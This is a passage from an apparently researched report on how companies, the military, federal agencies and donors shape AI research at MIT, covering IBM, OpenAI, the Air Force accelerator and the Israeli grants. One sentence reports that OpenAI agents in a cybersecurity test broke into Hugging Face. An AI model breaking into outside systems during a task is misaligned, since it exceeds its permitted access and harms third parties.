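The partners signed a new agreement, and Chandrakasan spoke of working together for the next ten years. But *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, by MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM, gives no funding figure, so IBM may be paying more or less than before. The partners also haven't announced who owns the new lab's inventions or whether other companies can still join.

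The theme on social effects did not last. In 2021 MIT still listed the economic and ethical implications of AI among the lab's aims, as did Cox and Oliva in 2022. The theme was already less prominent by then, since their map of the lab's research had a heading for "Trusted AI" but none for effects on society. Neither the 2026 announcement nor the call for proposals mentions such effects. IBM and MIT do promise reliability, transparency and trust, but as qualities AI systems need for business use.

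A professor could still propose a project on bias under the AI heading, and Andreas has studied what goes on inside language models. The economics of automation would be harder to fit in. The projects the lab chose in August 2026 would be better evidence of what gets studied than its headings.

### Whose problems?

Cox credits the partnership's success to IBM's long commitment and to the staff it placed next to the campus. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he recalled an MIT professor who liked working with IBM because it drove him toward interesting problems. Cox added that IBM could help MIT researchers find problems they hadn't considered, with answers that were usually of general scientific interest.

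This is steering, and an IBM director describes it happily. It isn't necessarily harmful, since academics can otherwise spend years on problems that matter to nobody else. MIT also gets things it would struggle to buy. Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who works on making language models smaller and cheaper to run, said the partnership let students run large-scale experiments and see their research put to use.

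The worry is that IBM's products increasingly determine what the lab studies. *Big Names, Big Funding*, Inside Philanthropy's account of the original deal, noted that the partners put a big emphasis on commercial uses. In 2022–23 the lab moved towards generative AI, citing its "enterprise potential", and held an event to tell researchers about the shift and that year's proposal process. A year later, Cox and Oliva reported that a significant part of the lab's research had gone into improving IBM's Granite models and watsonx software.

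IBM was only one reason for the shift. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, AI researchers everywhere were changing direction, including many with no corporate sponsor. Still, a professor who heard at that event which subjects the lab wanted had good reason to propose one of them.

IBM's commercial interests probably help some kinds of risk research. Banks and hospitals don't want software that discriminates, produces false information or gives results no one can explain, so IBM has good reason to pay for work on these faults. It has much less reason to study harms to people who aren't its customers, such as workers who lose their jobs. The 2026 lab no longer has a research theme that would make up for this.

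## What have AI companies paid for at MIT since ChatGPT?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI and several companies that use AI have supported small research projects at MIT, and OpenAI has supplied computing and access to its models. Most of the projects MIT has described are about using generative AI, for example to teach calculus or improvise with musicians. OpenAI also worked with the Media Lab on a study of whether ChatGPT makes people lonely, and it hired one of MIT's best-known researchers on AI robustness. The value of this support to MIT is unclear, so it can't be compared with IBM's $240 million.

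### The Generative AI Impact Consortium

In February 2025, MIT launched a consortium on generative AI (systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or other material) with six companies as founding members. The launch announcement quoted an executive from each company on why it had joined (MIT, 2025).

| Founding member | Business | What its executive hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Analog Devices | Computer chips | MIT experts working on "problems we care about" |
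| Coca-Cola | Soft drinks | Faster innovation with AI, developed responsibly |
| OpenAI | AI models | Links between AI research and the expertise of other industries |
| SK Telecom | Telecommunications | A stronger position in AI agents, chips and data centres |
| Tata Group | Indian conglomerate | Work on ethics, privacy and bias, and faster adoption of AI in its own companies |
| TWG Global | Investment | Lessons from how other companies adopt AI |

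OpenAI is the only one of the first six founding members whose main business is AI models. Tata's executive was the only one to name particular harms. Nobody mentioned loss of human control, though executives rarely discuss catastrophes in launch announcements. A seventh founding member, the health-data company InterSystems (2025), joined that April. The consulting firm McKinsey joined as an adviser.

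MIT's stated aims put more emphasis on risk. Dan Huttenlocher, the dean of computing, posed three questions for the consortium, two of which mention avoiding risks or making AI safer. Anantha Chandrakasan, who negotiated the IBM partnership, leads the consortium, and two professors, Vivek Farias and Tim Kraska, direct it.

According to the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium's *Making MGAIC*, founding members "drive the strategic direction" of the consortium and fund ideas from MIT's researchers. They also attend workshops and meet students they might hire. The launch announcement doesn't give the fee or the terms on inventions, although Farias called the consortium "an open-source initiative".

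Companies can also buy other memberships at MIT. At MIT CSAIL, a member company can pay an additional fee to join the board of a research initiative and vote on which projects to fund. Companies that join the MIT Media Lab may use everything it creates during their membership without paying royalties, and those at a higher membership level can also place an employee there.

The consortium's professors seem to have more say than its member companies over most of the grants. In a press release carried by The Manila Times (2025), SK Telecom described faculty leaders as playing "a central role" in selecting projects and research teams. Nearly 250 faculty members submitted 180 proposals in the first call. The consortium chose 55 for seed grants, and its founding companies agreed to fund several more, according to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*.

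A proposal could therefore be funded by the consortium or directly by a company. If the consortium turned down a project on designing chips with AI, for example, Analog Devices could still pay for it, but no company would probably have paid for a project on how AI companies mislead the public. However, the companies directly funded far fewer projects than the consortium did, and nobody reported that applicants needed a company partner, as applicants do at IBM's laboratory.

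MIT sources differ on the number of grants. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* gives 36 successful proposals out of 180, not 55, which would make the success rate 20% rather than 31%. More than 30 recipients spoke at the kickoff event in May 2025, which fits either figure.

### What the grants are for

MIT's accounts of the first round and the consortium's home page describe seven projects.

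| Project | Subject | About risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors for early literacy | Education | No |
| Calculus tutoring for underserved high-school students | Education | No |
| AI agents that improvise with live musicians | Music | No |
| A standard way to evaluate cities' climate policies | Environment | No |
| Touch sensing for robots | Robotics | No |
| How AI agents' choices differ from people's | Human and AI decisions | Partly |
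| AI models that improve human agency | Human and AI decisions | Partly |

Two of the seven are at least partly about risk, though neither is clearly about catastrophe. In the study of AI agents' choices, Pattie Maes and Manuel Cherep of the Media Lab are looking for differences between a language model's decisions and a person's. Any differences would matter to people who let an agent shop or book travel, and to anyone worried that more powerful agents will pursue aims people don't share.

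In the human agency project, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Jacob Andreas and Asuman Ozdaglar plan to train models to be more transparent and predictable to the people who work with them, and to measure how AI affects human decisions. Acemoglu is a prominent critic of the technology industry's enthusiasm for replacing workers, so critics could take part despite OpenAI's membership.

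Seven projects are too few to estimate what share of the whole round is applications, and MIT probably picked lively examples for its announcements. A robot that plays jazz suits a five-minute talk better than a method for auditing chatbots does. The titles of all the proposals, funded and rejected, would show how much the consortium favours applications.

Its call did ask for "high-impact uses" of generative AI, which steers applicants towards applications before anyone judges a proposal. MIT had run a call with a different emphasis shortly before. MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* describes 16 proposals, chosen by a faculty committee, on the technology's impact as well as its applications, in subjects including privacy, art, drug discovery and ageing.

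Dropbox and its co-founder Andrew Houston, an MIT graduate, paid for a narrower set of seven seed grants. MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence for augmentation and productivity* describes the theme as better management and higher productivity in modern workplaces. A researcher could study employee surveillance under that theme, but it suggests research that helps managers.

### Credits are not cash

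In March 2025, a month after the consortium began, OpenAI announced a separate programme called NextGenAI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the company committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access for 15 institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's software send requests directly to OpenAI's models.

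OpenAI said that MIT's students and faculty could use the API and computing funds to train and adjust their own models and develop new applications. It didn't disclose MIT's share. An even split among the 15 institutions would give each $3.3 million, slightly less than FutureTech received from Open Philanthropy in 2025. But the institutions range from a library to the whole California State University system, so their shares probably differ a lot.

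The University of Michigan, a partner university, has published more detail about its terms. *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* lists API credits, money for computing from a provider of the university's choice, research grants for faculty and joint projects with OpenAI. MIT may have similar terms, but OpenAI mentions neither research grants nor joint projects in its description of MIT's benefits.

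API credits work like a prepaid card, as AAU, an association of research universities, explains in its account of the programme. The card is good at only one shop. Suppose a laboratory wants to find out which of three companies' chatbots flatters users most. With $60,000 in cash, it could spend $10,000 on each company's models and $30,000 on a research assistant. With $60,000 in OpenAI credits, it could test OpenAI's models very thoroughly, but it couldn't test the other two or pay the assistant. (The numbers are invented.)

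Free access may lead researchers to criticize the donor more than its competitors. A laboratory with free access to OpenAI's models, for example, might publish three papers on flaws in ChatGPT and none on its rivals, even if OpenAI asked for nothing. Free access also makes the donor's models the standard ones that students learn to use, which is good for the donor's business.

Credits cost OpenAI less than a cash grant of the same face value if it has spare computing capacity. They can also run out before the research is finished. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a smaller scheme, open to researchers generally, that offers each applicant up to $1,000 in credits. These last 12 months and work only on publicly available models, so a safety researcher who wants to examine a model before its release needs a different arrangement.

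This dependence matters more for some research than for others. A laboratory that only sends questions to a chatbot can switch to another company's fairly easily, if it can pay. Switching is much harder for researchers who have adjusted a model on OpenAI's servers, because they can't take the model with them. And if OpenAI retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the original experiment. Michigan's computing money avoids these problems, since researchers can spend it elsewhere and use models they can download and keep.

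MIT also pays for some access itself, giving faculty, staff, postdocs and graduate students $30 a month in API credits through its Parley service. That is $360 a year per person, enough for a student to try an idea but not for a large experiment. Research groups can buy more credits from their own budgets. R&D World reported that OpenAI has offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academic researchers.

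### Who held the data on ChatGPT and loneliness?

OpenAI and the Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025 on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI led an analysis of ordinary use on its platform. The Media Lab led the main report on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of the chatbot.

| Part of the work | Who led it | Who held the data | What could outsiders repeat? |
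|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of over 3 million conversations | OpenAI | OpenAI | The method, but not on the same conversations |
| Survey of 4,076 users | OpenAI | OpenAI, which linked answers to accounts | A survey, but without the link to accounts |
| Four-week trial with 981 people | The Media Lab and OpenAI together | Both teams analysed the results; the chats took place on OpenAI's accounts | A similar trial, though perhaps not with the same voice settings |

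Phang, Lampe and colleagues used a language model to label conversations for the platform analysis in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The model first checked for broad signs, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent. If it found one, it checked for related details, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The software stored only the labels, and no employee read the conversations.

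That design protected users, but it also means outside researchers can't check whether the software mislabelled any of the 3 million conversations. The team had validated the labelling software on a small set of internal examples, and found that its labels roughly matched about 400 users' survey answers. OpenAI published the instructions it gave the software, so other researchers can try them on their own data.

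Phang and colleagues found that a small group of people accounted for much of the emotional use. They studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For the majority, most of the labels for emotional use almost never appeared. Among the top tenth, the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

The trial was more open to outside scrutiny. The two teams obtained ethics approval together and publicly registered their main questions before starting, which makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing result later. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, but only 981 finished. The teams assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

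In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the fall.

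The results for voice were better for OpenAI, at least initially. Among people who spent the same amount of time chatting, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the engaging voice also led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. The equal-time comparison leaves out this effect, which may matter most, since a voice that is harmless per minute could still do harm by keeping people talking. At high levels of use, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared.

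Fang and colleagues also published a comparison of the chatbots' behavior, in which their software flagged the engaging voice chatbot for ignoring users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for the text chatbot. Part of this may have been a technical fault, since a voice system can interrupt someone who has paused to think.

So OpenAI did allow unwelcome findings to be published, with its own employees named as authors alongside MIT researchers. Four of the trial report's eleven authors worked for OpenAI, as the title page shows. OpenAI presumably supplied the accounts and the special voice settings. It is unclear who paid the participants, who each received $100 for finishing, or about $98,000 in total.

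OpenAI had more influence over what the researchers could ask, because it decided which users on its platform to examine and which records to keep. If one of its teams had run another analysis of the same conversations and disliked the result, outsiders couldn't know, because the public registration covered only the trial. There is no evidence that this happened, but a university normally can't offer much reassurance about data it doesn't hold.

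Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs" and that studies published by companies often answer the companies' own questions. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups design and run their own studies of conversations with its Claude models, using its privacy-protecting software. The groups, none of them at MIT, came from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

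Under that arrangement the outsiders choose the question, though Anthropic still holds the data and chooses the outsiders. An MIT researcher who had published something hostile might reasonably wonder whether they would be picked next time. The Media Lab's experience is mildly encouraging. Maes, the senior MIT author on the ChatGPT papers, was among the first to win grants from the consortium that OpenAI helped found. But professors had a central role in choosing the winners, so the award is weak evidence of OpenAI's own attitude.

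### Professors who join AI companies

Aleksander Madry, the robustness researcher whom Open Philanthropy had funded, took leave from MIT in 2023 to join OpenAI. That October, OpenAI put him in charge of its new preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nine months later, OpenAI moved him to research on how AI models reason.

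When Madry moved to OpenAI, MIT lost a researcher and received no money, but the move may matter more than a grant. OpenAI gained someone who had spent years showing how easily AI models fail, and Madry gained access to models that no university could afford to build. But OpenAI could also decide what he published and reassign him when it liked, and a tenured professor at MIT has far more protection from both.

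Madry was already working on the safety of AI models when OpenAI hired him, and OpenAI wanted that expertise, so the move doesn't look like the company steering research. The larger effect may be on people still at MIT. Students who see their adviser leave for a company learn where the best-equipped research happens, and some will avoid offending a company they hope to join.

Leave and consulting create different conflicts of interest. A professor on unpaid leave works for the company full-time and gives up most campus duties, usually for no more than a year or two unless the university makes an exception. A professor who consults stays on campus and, under MIT's limit of about one day a week, may advise a company while supervising research on its products. Leave separates the two jobs, but AI companies often pay partly in shares, which the professor may still own after returning. MIT's rules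 on disclosing financial interests would then apply to research that affects the company.

Administrators have such ties too. Huttenlocher, who helps oversee the consortium, joined Amazon's board in 2016. Amazon isn't a founding member of the consortium, but the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics was a keynote speaker at a consortium symposium that the MIT Media Lab advertised. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also a featured speaker.

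### Deals and silence in 2026

None of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon appears to have announced a campus-wide agreement with MIT in 2026. Smaller, unannounced grants are quite possible.

Anthropic was spending heavily on partnerships outside MIT. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a three-year, $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. It also lists an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation of AI models, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If those plans hold, Accenture will have far more money for testing Anthropic's models than any MIT laboratory has for studying AI risk.

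In July of that year, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. MIT, an OpenAI partner, doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the attack or said whether it reviewed its arrangements with the company.

A month after the break-in, MIT's president wrote to the whole university about AI. In *AI and education*, Kornbluth (2026) called it "a kind of superpower" with "disturbing risks". She did not name any company or incident, unsurprisingly, since the letter introduced a report on teaching. She also told faculty that MIT was preparing central support to help them make the most of AI in their research, which will probably mean more use of the companies' models.

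## What do the Pentagon and the federal science agencies pay for?

The Defense Department pays MIT researchers to build AI for military use and to make it reliable, secure and hard for an enemy to fool. It seldom pays for research on the harm that military AI could do when it works as intended. The AI awards from civilian agencies that MIT announced in 2026 mainly fund the use of AI in science. Federally funded research on campus has shrunk by more than a fifth in a year, and companies and donors have replaced only a small part of what was lost.

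### From Project MAC to Lincoln Laboratory

The Pentagon was the first big funder of AI at MIT. In 1963 its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) gave the university about $2 million to start Project MAC, which worked on ways for many people to share one computer. The project, from which CSAIL descends, took in the AI group that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had founded four years earlier.

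J. C. R. Licklider, the ARPA official behind the grant, had taught at MIT and later returned to direct Project MAC. He liked to pick talented people and let them choose their own problems, so the first AI researchers had a lot of freedom for people funded by the military. Congress narrowed that freedom in 1969 by requiring the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct relationship to a military function.

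While students were protesting against weapons research, MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. It kept Lincoln Laboratory, which dates from 1951 and built the country's first air defence system.

Lincoln is a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs to do long-term work for the government. Such centres may not make products, compete with industry or work for commercial companies, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. MIT charges no fee for running Lincoln, and the Air Force reimburses the costs. MIT and the Air Force renewed their contract in 2025 for five years, with an option for five more, MIT News reported. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* gives the contract's value as $12.21 billion up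 to March 2030. This is probably a ceiling, since it averages about $2.4 billion a year and Lincoln's sponsored revenue in fiscal 2025 was $1.5 billion.

A committee of Pentagon officials reviews MIT Lincoln Laboratory's proposed programme and five-year plan every year. Lincoln's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) names the committee's members, including the directors of the Missile Defense Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) and the acting director of DARPA. Lincoln presents itself as an unbiased adviser to the government. It can be frank about a company's product because it has nothing to sell, but it is badly placed to tell the Pentagon that a weapon shouldn't exist.

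It is hard to say how much of Lincoln's work is AI, because MIT divides the laboratory's funding by mission. For example, air, missile and maritime defence gets 20% and cybersecurity and information sciences gets 6%, and both use AI. In 2025 Lincoln's engineers flew an IBM chip called NorthPole on a test aircraft, where it spotted vehicles on the ground using much less power than rival chips. They also wrote software that simulates the radar signatures of missiles, so defence companies can train AI to recognise the real ones.

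### The Air Force's AI Accelerator

Most of Lincoln's work is done off campus, but the Air Force also pays for AI research by MIT's professors and students. In 2019 it founded the AI Accelerator with MIT and planned to spend about $15 million a year on it, according to MIT News. Five years at that rate would total $75 million, more than three times Coefficient Giving's known commitments to AI work at MIT. The Air Force and MIT extended the agreement for another five years in May 2024, but the Air Force's announcement (DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, *Accelerating Into the Future*) doesn't include a budget, so current spending may be higher or lower.

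The Air Force usually advertises topics and waits for applications. Here it chose the first ten projects jointly with MIT, and each had to have both a military and a civilian use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT*. Twelve active-duty troops and four reservists, three of whom ran AI companies in civilian life, joined the research teams. They wrote some of the code and explained how users such as pilots would use the result. They probably influence the research more than the original choice of projects did, much as IBM's scientists do in its partnership with MIT.

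The Accelerator's researchers can publish a great deal, and its teams had produced nearly 500 papers by the time of the renewal. Four flying squadrons were also using an AI scheduling assistant that one team had built. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme as a way to expand America's competitive advantage in defence and civilian sectors. Some people who fear advanced AI think an arms race would make companies and governments careless. They could reasonably see the Accelerator as adding to that danger, even if every project made some system safer.

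Several of its researchers also have corporate or philanthropic sponsors, so MIT's AI researchers can't be divided neatly by type of funder. Neil Thompson, whose FutureTech group gets most of Coefficient Giving's AI money at MIT, is on a team that makes AI programs run faster. Tim Kraska, who helps direct the consortium that OpenAI joined, leads a project on databases. Jacob Andreas, who leads AI research for MIT at the new IBM laboratory, is on a team studying AI diplomacy.

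### Which dangers does the military pay to study?

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator lists 15 projects on its research page, and six of them deal with some kind of danger.

| Project | MIT leader | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and secure AI models | Jim Glass | Models make things up, leak secrets or fail on certain inputs |
| Explainable AI and "transparent value alignment" | Julie Shah | People rely on a machine too much or too little |
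| Agents for conflict resolution | Phillip Isola | AI agents with different goals fail to cooperate |
| Teams of human and AI pilots | Hamsa Balakrishnan | Collisions in crowded airspace and orbits |
| Radio signals | Gregory Wornell | Interference and hostile attacks |
| Computer networks | Alex Pentland | Cyberattacks |

The first four are at least partly about harm from AI systems, while the last two mostly use AI against other threats. Four out of 15 is a slightly higher share than the 16% to 22% at IBM's laboratory in 2020–21, though both counts are small and are based on brief descriptions.

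Glass's project is the closest to what a bank or hospital would want. His team starts from the premise that the military can make only limited use of language models while they invent facts and leak information. One of the project's methods, SecureLLM, applies file permissions to language models. Suppose a base has separate files on aircraft repairs, flight plans and medical records. If engineers train one model on all three, a clever user might get it to reveal a medical record. With SecureLLM, they train a separate add-on for each set of files, and the software loads only the add-ons that the user has permission to see. A mechanic can't extract medical records because the model he uses wasn't trained on them. The method doesn't stop someone who has permission from misusing it.

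Shah's project shows that funders can mean different things by "value alignment." Many AI safety researchers use the term for giving a powerful system goals that match what people want, so that it doesn't act against them. Shah's team wants people and machines to anticipate each other's actions, so that a person knows when to rely on the machine. The two problems overlap, because someone who can't predict a system will struggle to notice that its goals are wrong. But the Air Force's version assumes that the machine's goals already largely match those of the people it works with.

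DARPA has paid for similar work through a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and was meant to help soldiers and analysts understand why a model had reached a conclusion. The programme helped fund a group at MIT, including David Bau, that looked for the parts of an image-generating network responsible for particular objects. The researchers could, for example, remove trees from the pictures by switching off the units linked to them. IBM's laboratory also supported that work, and Open Philanthropy later funded Bau at Northeastern.

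Another DARPA programme, which began in 2019, looked for defences against inputs designed to deceive AI. The military worries, for example, that an enemy will disguise a tank. Earlier defences often stopped one kind of attack but failed against the next, so DARPA wanted defences that worked against many kinds. Aleksander Madry's laboratory thanked DARPA in papers on robustness from about this time, when the laboratory also had money from Open Philanthropy.

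The military's definition of risk is therefore useful to people with different fears, but it has large gaps. None of the 15 Accelerator projects is about discrimination, whether AI makes governments quicker to go to war, whether better surveillance threatens people who are not enemies, or whether a highly capable system might resist human control. Daniela Rus, who directs CSAIL and leads the Accelerator for MIT, says its projects consider effects on society from the outset. That may be true, but a team that improves the reading of surveillance images can consider those effects and still not be free to conclude that the Air Force should have fewer images.

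### Physics and the Genesis Mission

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded an MIT-led institute on AI and physics since 2020. The institute also includes researchers from Harvard, Northeastern, Tufts and Boston University. In June 2026 the NSF renewed its support for five years and raised the funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* (2026). The increase roughly matches inflation since 2020, so the institute can probably do about as much as before.

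The institute's members use AI to sort data from particle colliders and to improve the detection of gravitational waves. They also use ideas from physics to make neural networks more reliable and easier to interpret. If a law of physics stays the same when a scene rotates, researchers can build that symmetry into a network so that the network doesn't have to learn it from thousands of rotated examples. Max Tegmark, a member of the institute, studies how neural networks work inside and worries that AI could cause human extinction, but a colleague could do much the same research only to improve physics.

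The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is more plainly about applications. It aims to speed up discoveries in energy, science and national security by linking AI with supercomputers and laboratory instruments. In July 2026 the department chose 15 projects involving MIT, six of them led by MIT researchers, MIT News' *MIT projects selected for funding under US Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reported. The six are about:

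- extracting rare earth elements
- how materials fracture
- quantum sensors for testing fundamental physics
- the design of molecules that assemble themselves
- fusion
- data from particle colliders

None of the awards is about the dangers of AI. But the first-phase teams must rigorously evaluate the scientific merit of their methods, which could expose AI tools that produce false discoveries. MIT was still negotiating the awards when it announced them and gave no amounts.

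MIT researchers had submitted 176 proposals to the Genesis Mission by May. If all 15 funded projects came from those proposals, about one in twelve was funded, though the department may fund more later.

Dario Gil runs the Genesis Mission as the Energy Department's under secretary for science. He earned his PhD at MIT and used to co-chair IBM's laboratory there, so he knows MIT's AI researchers unusually well. That might help them even if he never sees their applications, because his programme may favour the kind of work he used to fund. But one success in twelve doesn't look like special treatment.

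### What did MIT lose in 2025 and 2026?

The new awards are small compared with the losses. Kornbluth told the university in May 2026 that federally funded research on campus was down more than 20% from a year earlier (*A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*). The number of new federal awards had also fallen by more than 20%, so the decline will probably continue. Congress had restored much of the agencies' funding in February, but the money wasn't reaching MIT as it normally did. Kornbluth didn't say how many existing grants the government had cancelled, or how many of those involved AI.

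In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department, the NSF and the Defense Department also threatened MIT's funding when each tried to limit overhead payments to 15% of direct costs. MIT currently gets about 41 cents of overhead for each dollar of direct costs, so a 15% limit would have cut those payments by almost two-thirds. MIT joined other universities in suing the Defense Department, and federal judges in Boston blocked all four limits that year.

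The universities fared worse on the endowment tax. Congress raised the rate to 8% for a few of the richest, and MIT expects to pay about $240 million a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IBM promised the same amount to its MIT partnership over ten years. The tax reduces the money MIT can spend at its own discretion, and an unfashionable project on AI risk might need that money most.

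On October 10, 2025, Kornbluth refused to sign the White House's "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". The government had offered nine universities favourable access to federal money if they accepted conditions on admissions, tuition, foreign students and campus speech. She replied that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone. An editorial in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2025) said her decision had protected academic freedom "at real financial cost", but that cost is hard to estimate because the endowment tax became law three months before she refused, and other universities also lost federal money. The NSF and Genesis awards show that the government didn't stop funding MIT altogether.

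Companies and donors replaced only part of the lost federal funding. MIT's federally funded campus research cost $571 million in fiscal 2025, so a 20% fall is about $114 million a year. Total sponsored research fell by 10%, or about $89 million. By these rough figures, other sponsors replaced about $25 million, a little over a fifth of the loss. MIT would need almost four more partnerships the size of IBM's to replace the rest.

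AI research has probably done better than most subjects, because companies want it. Kornbluth said MIT was "aggressively pursuing" new funding, especially from industry, and gave the IBM laboratory as an example. MIT doesn't publish separate accounts for AI, so outsiders can't check whether AI did better. Even if it did overall, the mix of topics may have changed, since companies have little reason to replace a lost federal grant for studying how their products harm workers.

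The change may affect students most. Kornbluth expected about 500 fewer graduate students outside the Sloan School, and said that senior professors with long records of winning grants were dropping students and whole lines of research. A student with a fellowship from a foundation or a company becomes more attractive to a professor who can't pay for anyone else. Private funders could therefore gain influence over research at MIT without giving more.

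### The Israeli defence ministry's grants

Israel's defence ministry has funded much less research at MIT than the Pentagon, but its funding has caused much more controversy. In *MIT Science For Genocide* (December 2024), the MIT Coalition for Palestine, which represents 19 student and faculty groups, reported that the ministry had put more than $3.7 million into MIT research since 2015, including work on drone swarms, pursuit algorithms and underwater surveillance. The coalition found the projects through MIT's internal grant-tracking software, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025).

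In May 2024 MIT's chancellor counted only three active contracts, worth $180,000. That figure and the $3.7 million may both be right, since the $3.7 million covers nearly ten years and the chancellor counted only contracts then running. Spread evenly, the $3.7 million is about $370,000 a year, or 0.04% of MIT's spending on campus research. Some of it wasn't for AI or robotics. *MIT lashes out at students and faculty*, published by BRICUP, a British group that campaigns for Palestinian universities, attributes over $900,000 to the biologist Christopher Voigt.

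The protesters concentrated on Rus. In an article republished as Mondoweiss' *Despite censorship and intimidation we continue to demand* (2024), they wrote that her project on "coreset compression algorithms" had received $425,000 from the ministry since 2021, citing MIT's own reports on sponsored research. (BRICUP gives nearly $300,000, which may be the amount spent.)

A coreset is a small, weighted sample of a large dataset that gives nearly the same answers as the whole. If *P* is the full data, *C* is the coreset and *x* is any answer that a program might consider, then

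|cost(*P*, *x*) − cost(*C*, *x*)| ≤ *ε* · cost(*P*, *x*)

where the cost measures how badly *x* fits the data and *ε* is the error that the designer will accept. Suppose a robot has a million distance readings and wants to find the wall that fits them best. With *ε* set at 0.01, it could test possible walls on perhaps a thousand weighted readings and misjudge each one's fit by at most 1%. That saves time and battery power, which matters for a warehouse robot, and also for a drone following someone.

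The protesters argued that Rus and her co-authors had such uses in mind. They quoted the phrases "city-scale observation systems" and "surveillance and vigilance" from her papers. In a July 2025 email to students, *Dorm Spam Response to Sally 07/09/25* (2025), they added that a co-author of one paper was an engineer at Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms company, and that another collaborator had presented the research to Elbit.

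MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, published the original article in November 2024 and withdrew it a month later. *NOTICE* (Montemayor, 2024) cited hostility towards Rus's laboratory and listed factual errors that the newspaper had identified with Rus's direction. According to these corrections, the US government funded the grant to support research with allies, the project was a collaboration with the University of Haifa, and its results were basic mathematics that could not be used in drones in the ways the protesters claimed.

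The Intercept reported that the Israeli military had sponsored several MIT projects with funds from the US Defense Department. If Rus's grant funded one of them, the two accounts of the money are consistent, because the money originally came from the US and MIT's records listed an Israeli sponsor.

In *Letter regarding events at CSAIL*, MIT's provost, Barnhart, and chancellor, Nobles, replied that the project complied with American law and MIT policy, that anyone in the world could read the results, and that the algorithm could improve robots in many fields. This is a stronger defence than the newspaper's correction, because it doesn't depend on denying military uses that the papers mention. It also weakens the protesters' practical case, since the Israeli military could read the published mathematics without paying for it. But it doesn't explain why the ministry paid. A sponsor may get early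 results, help from the researchers and influence over what they study next. The protesters also objected on moral grounds to MIT taking money from a military they accuse of genocide, even for research on Alzheimer's disease, and publishing the results doesn't address that objection.

The dispute became threatening in July 2025, when someone spray-painted CSAIL's building with messages against Israelis who have served in the military. MIT later said police had arrested a suspect with no connection to the university. Kornbluth defended Rus in a letter published by WHDH, a Boston television station, and said the grant had ended on schedule in November 2024, not because of any pressure. The protesters answered that at least three other grants from the ministry were still running.

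Markus Buehler, a civil engineering professor, gave up a grant from the ministry that summer, shortly after students publicised it on Instagram, according to The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025). Mila Halgren, an MIT postdoc and campaigner, has since found military research for Israel at 30 or more American universities (*US Universities Have Conducted at Least 70 Military Research Projects for Israel*, 2026).

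MIT restricted access to its grant software after the coalition's report, and again after students got around the restrictions. In 2025 it also took down the "Brown Book", its reports on who sponsors research, saying it wanted to match federal requirements and the usual practice elsewhere. The Brown Book covered far more than Israel, so its removal also took away one of the best records of which companies, agencies and foundations fund particular AI laboratories at MIT.

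## What did Stephen Schwarzman's gift create, and why was it opposed?

Stephen Schwarzman, the chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million to found a college of computing that would also study the ethics of AI. Critics objected to his politics and business ties, and to MIT's choice of Henry Kissinger as a speaker at the launch. MIT went ahead with the college and with Kissinger's appearance. The college has since filled most of the posts it shares with other departments, but its ethics programme has awarded at most about $2.9 million in research grants, very little of it for work on catastrophic risk.

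### The 2018 plan

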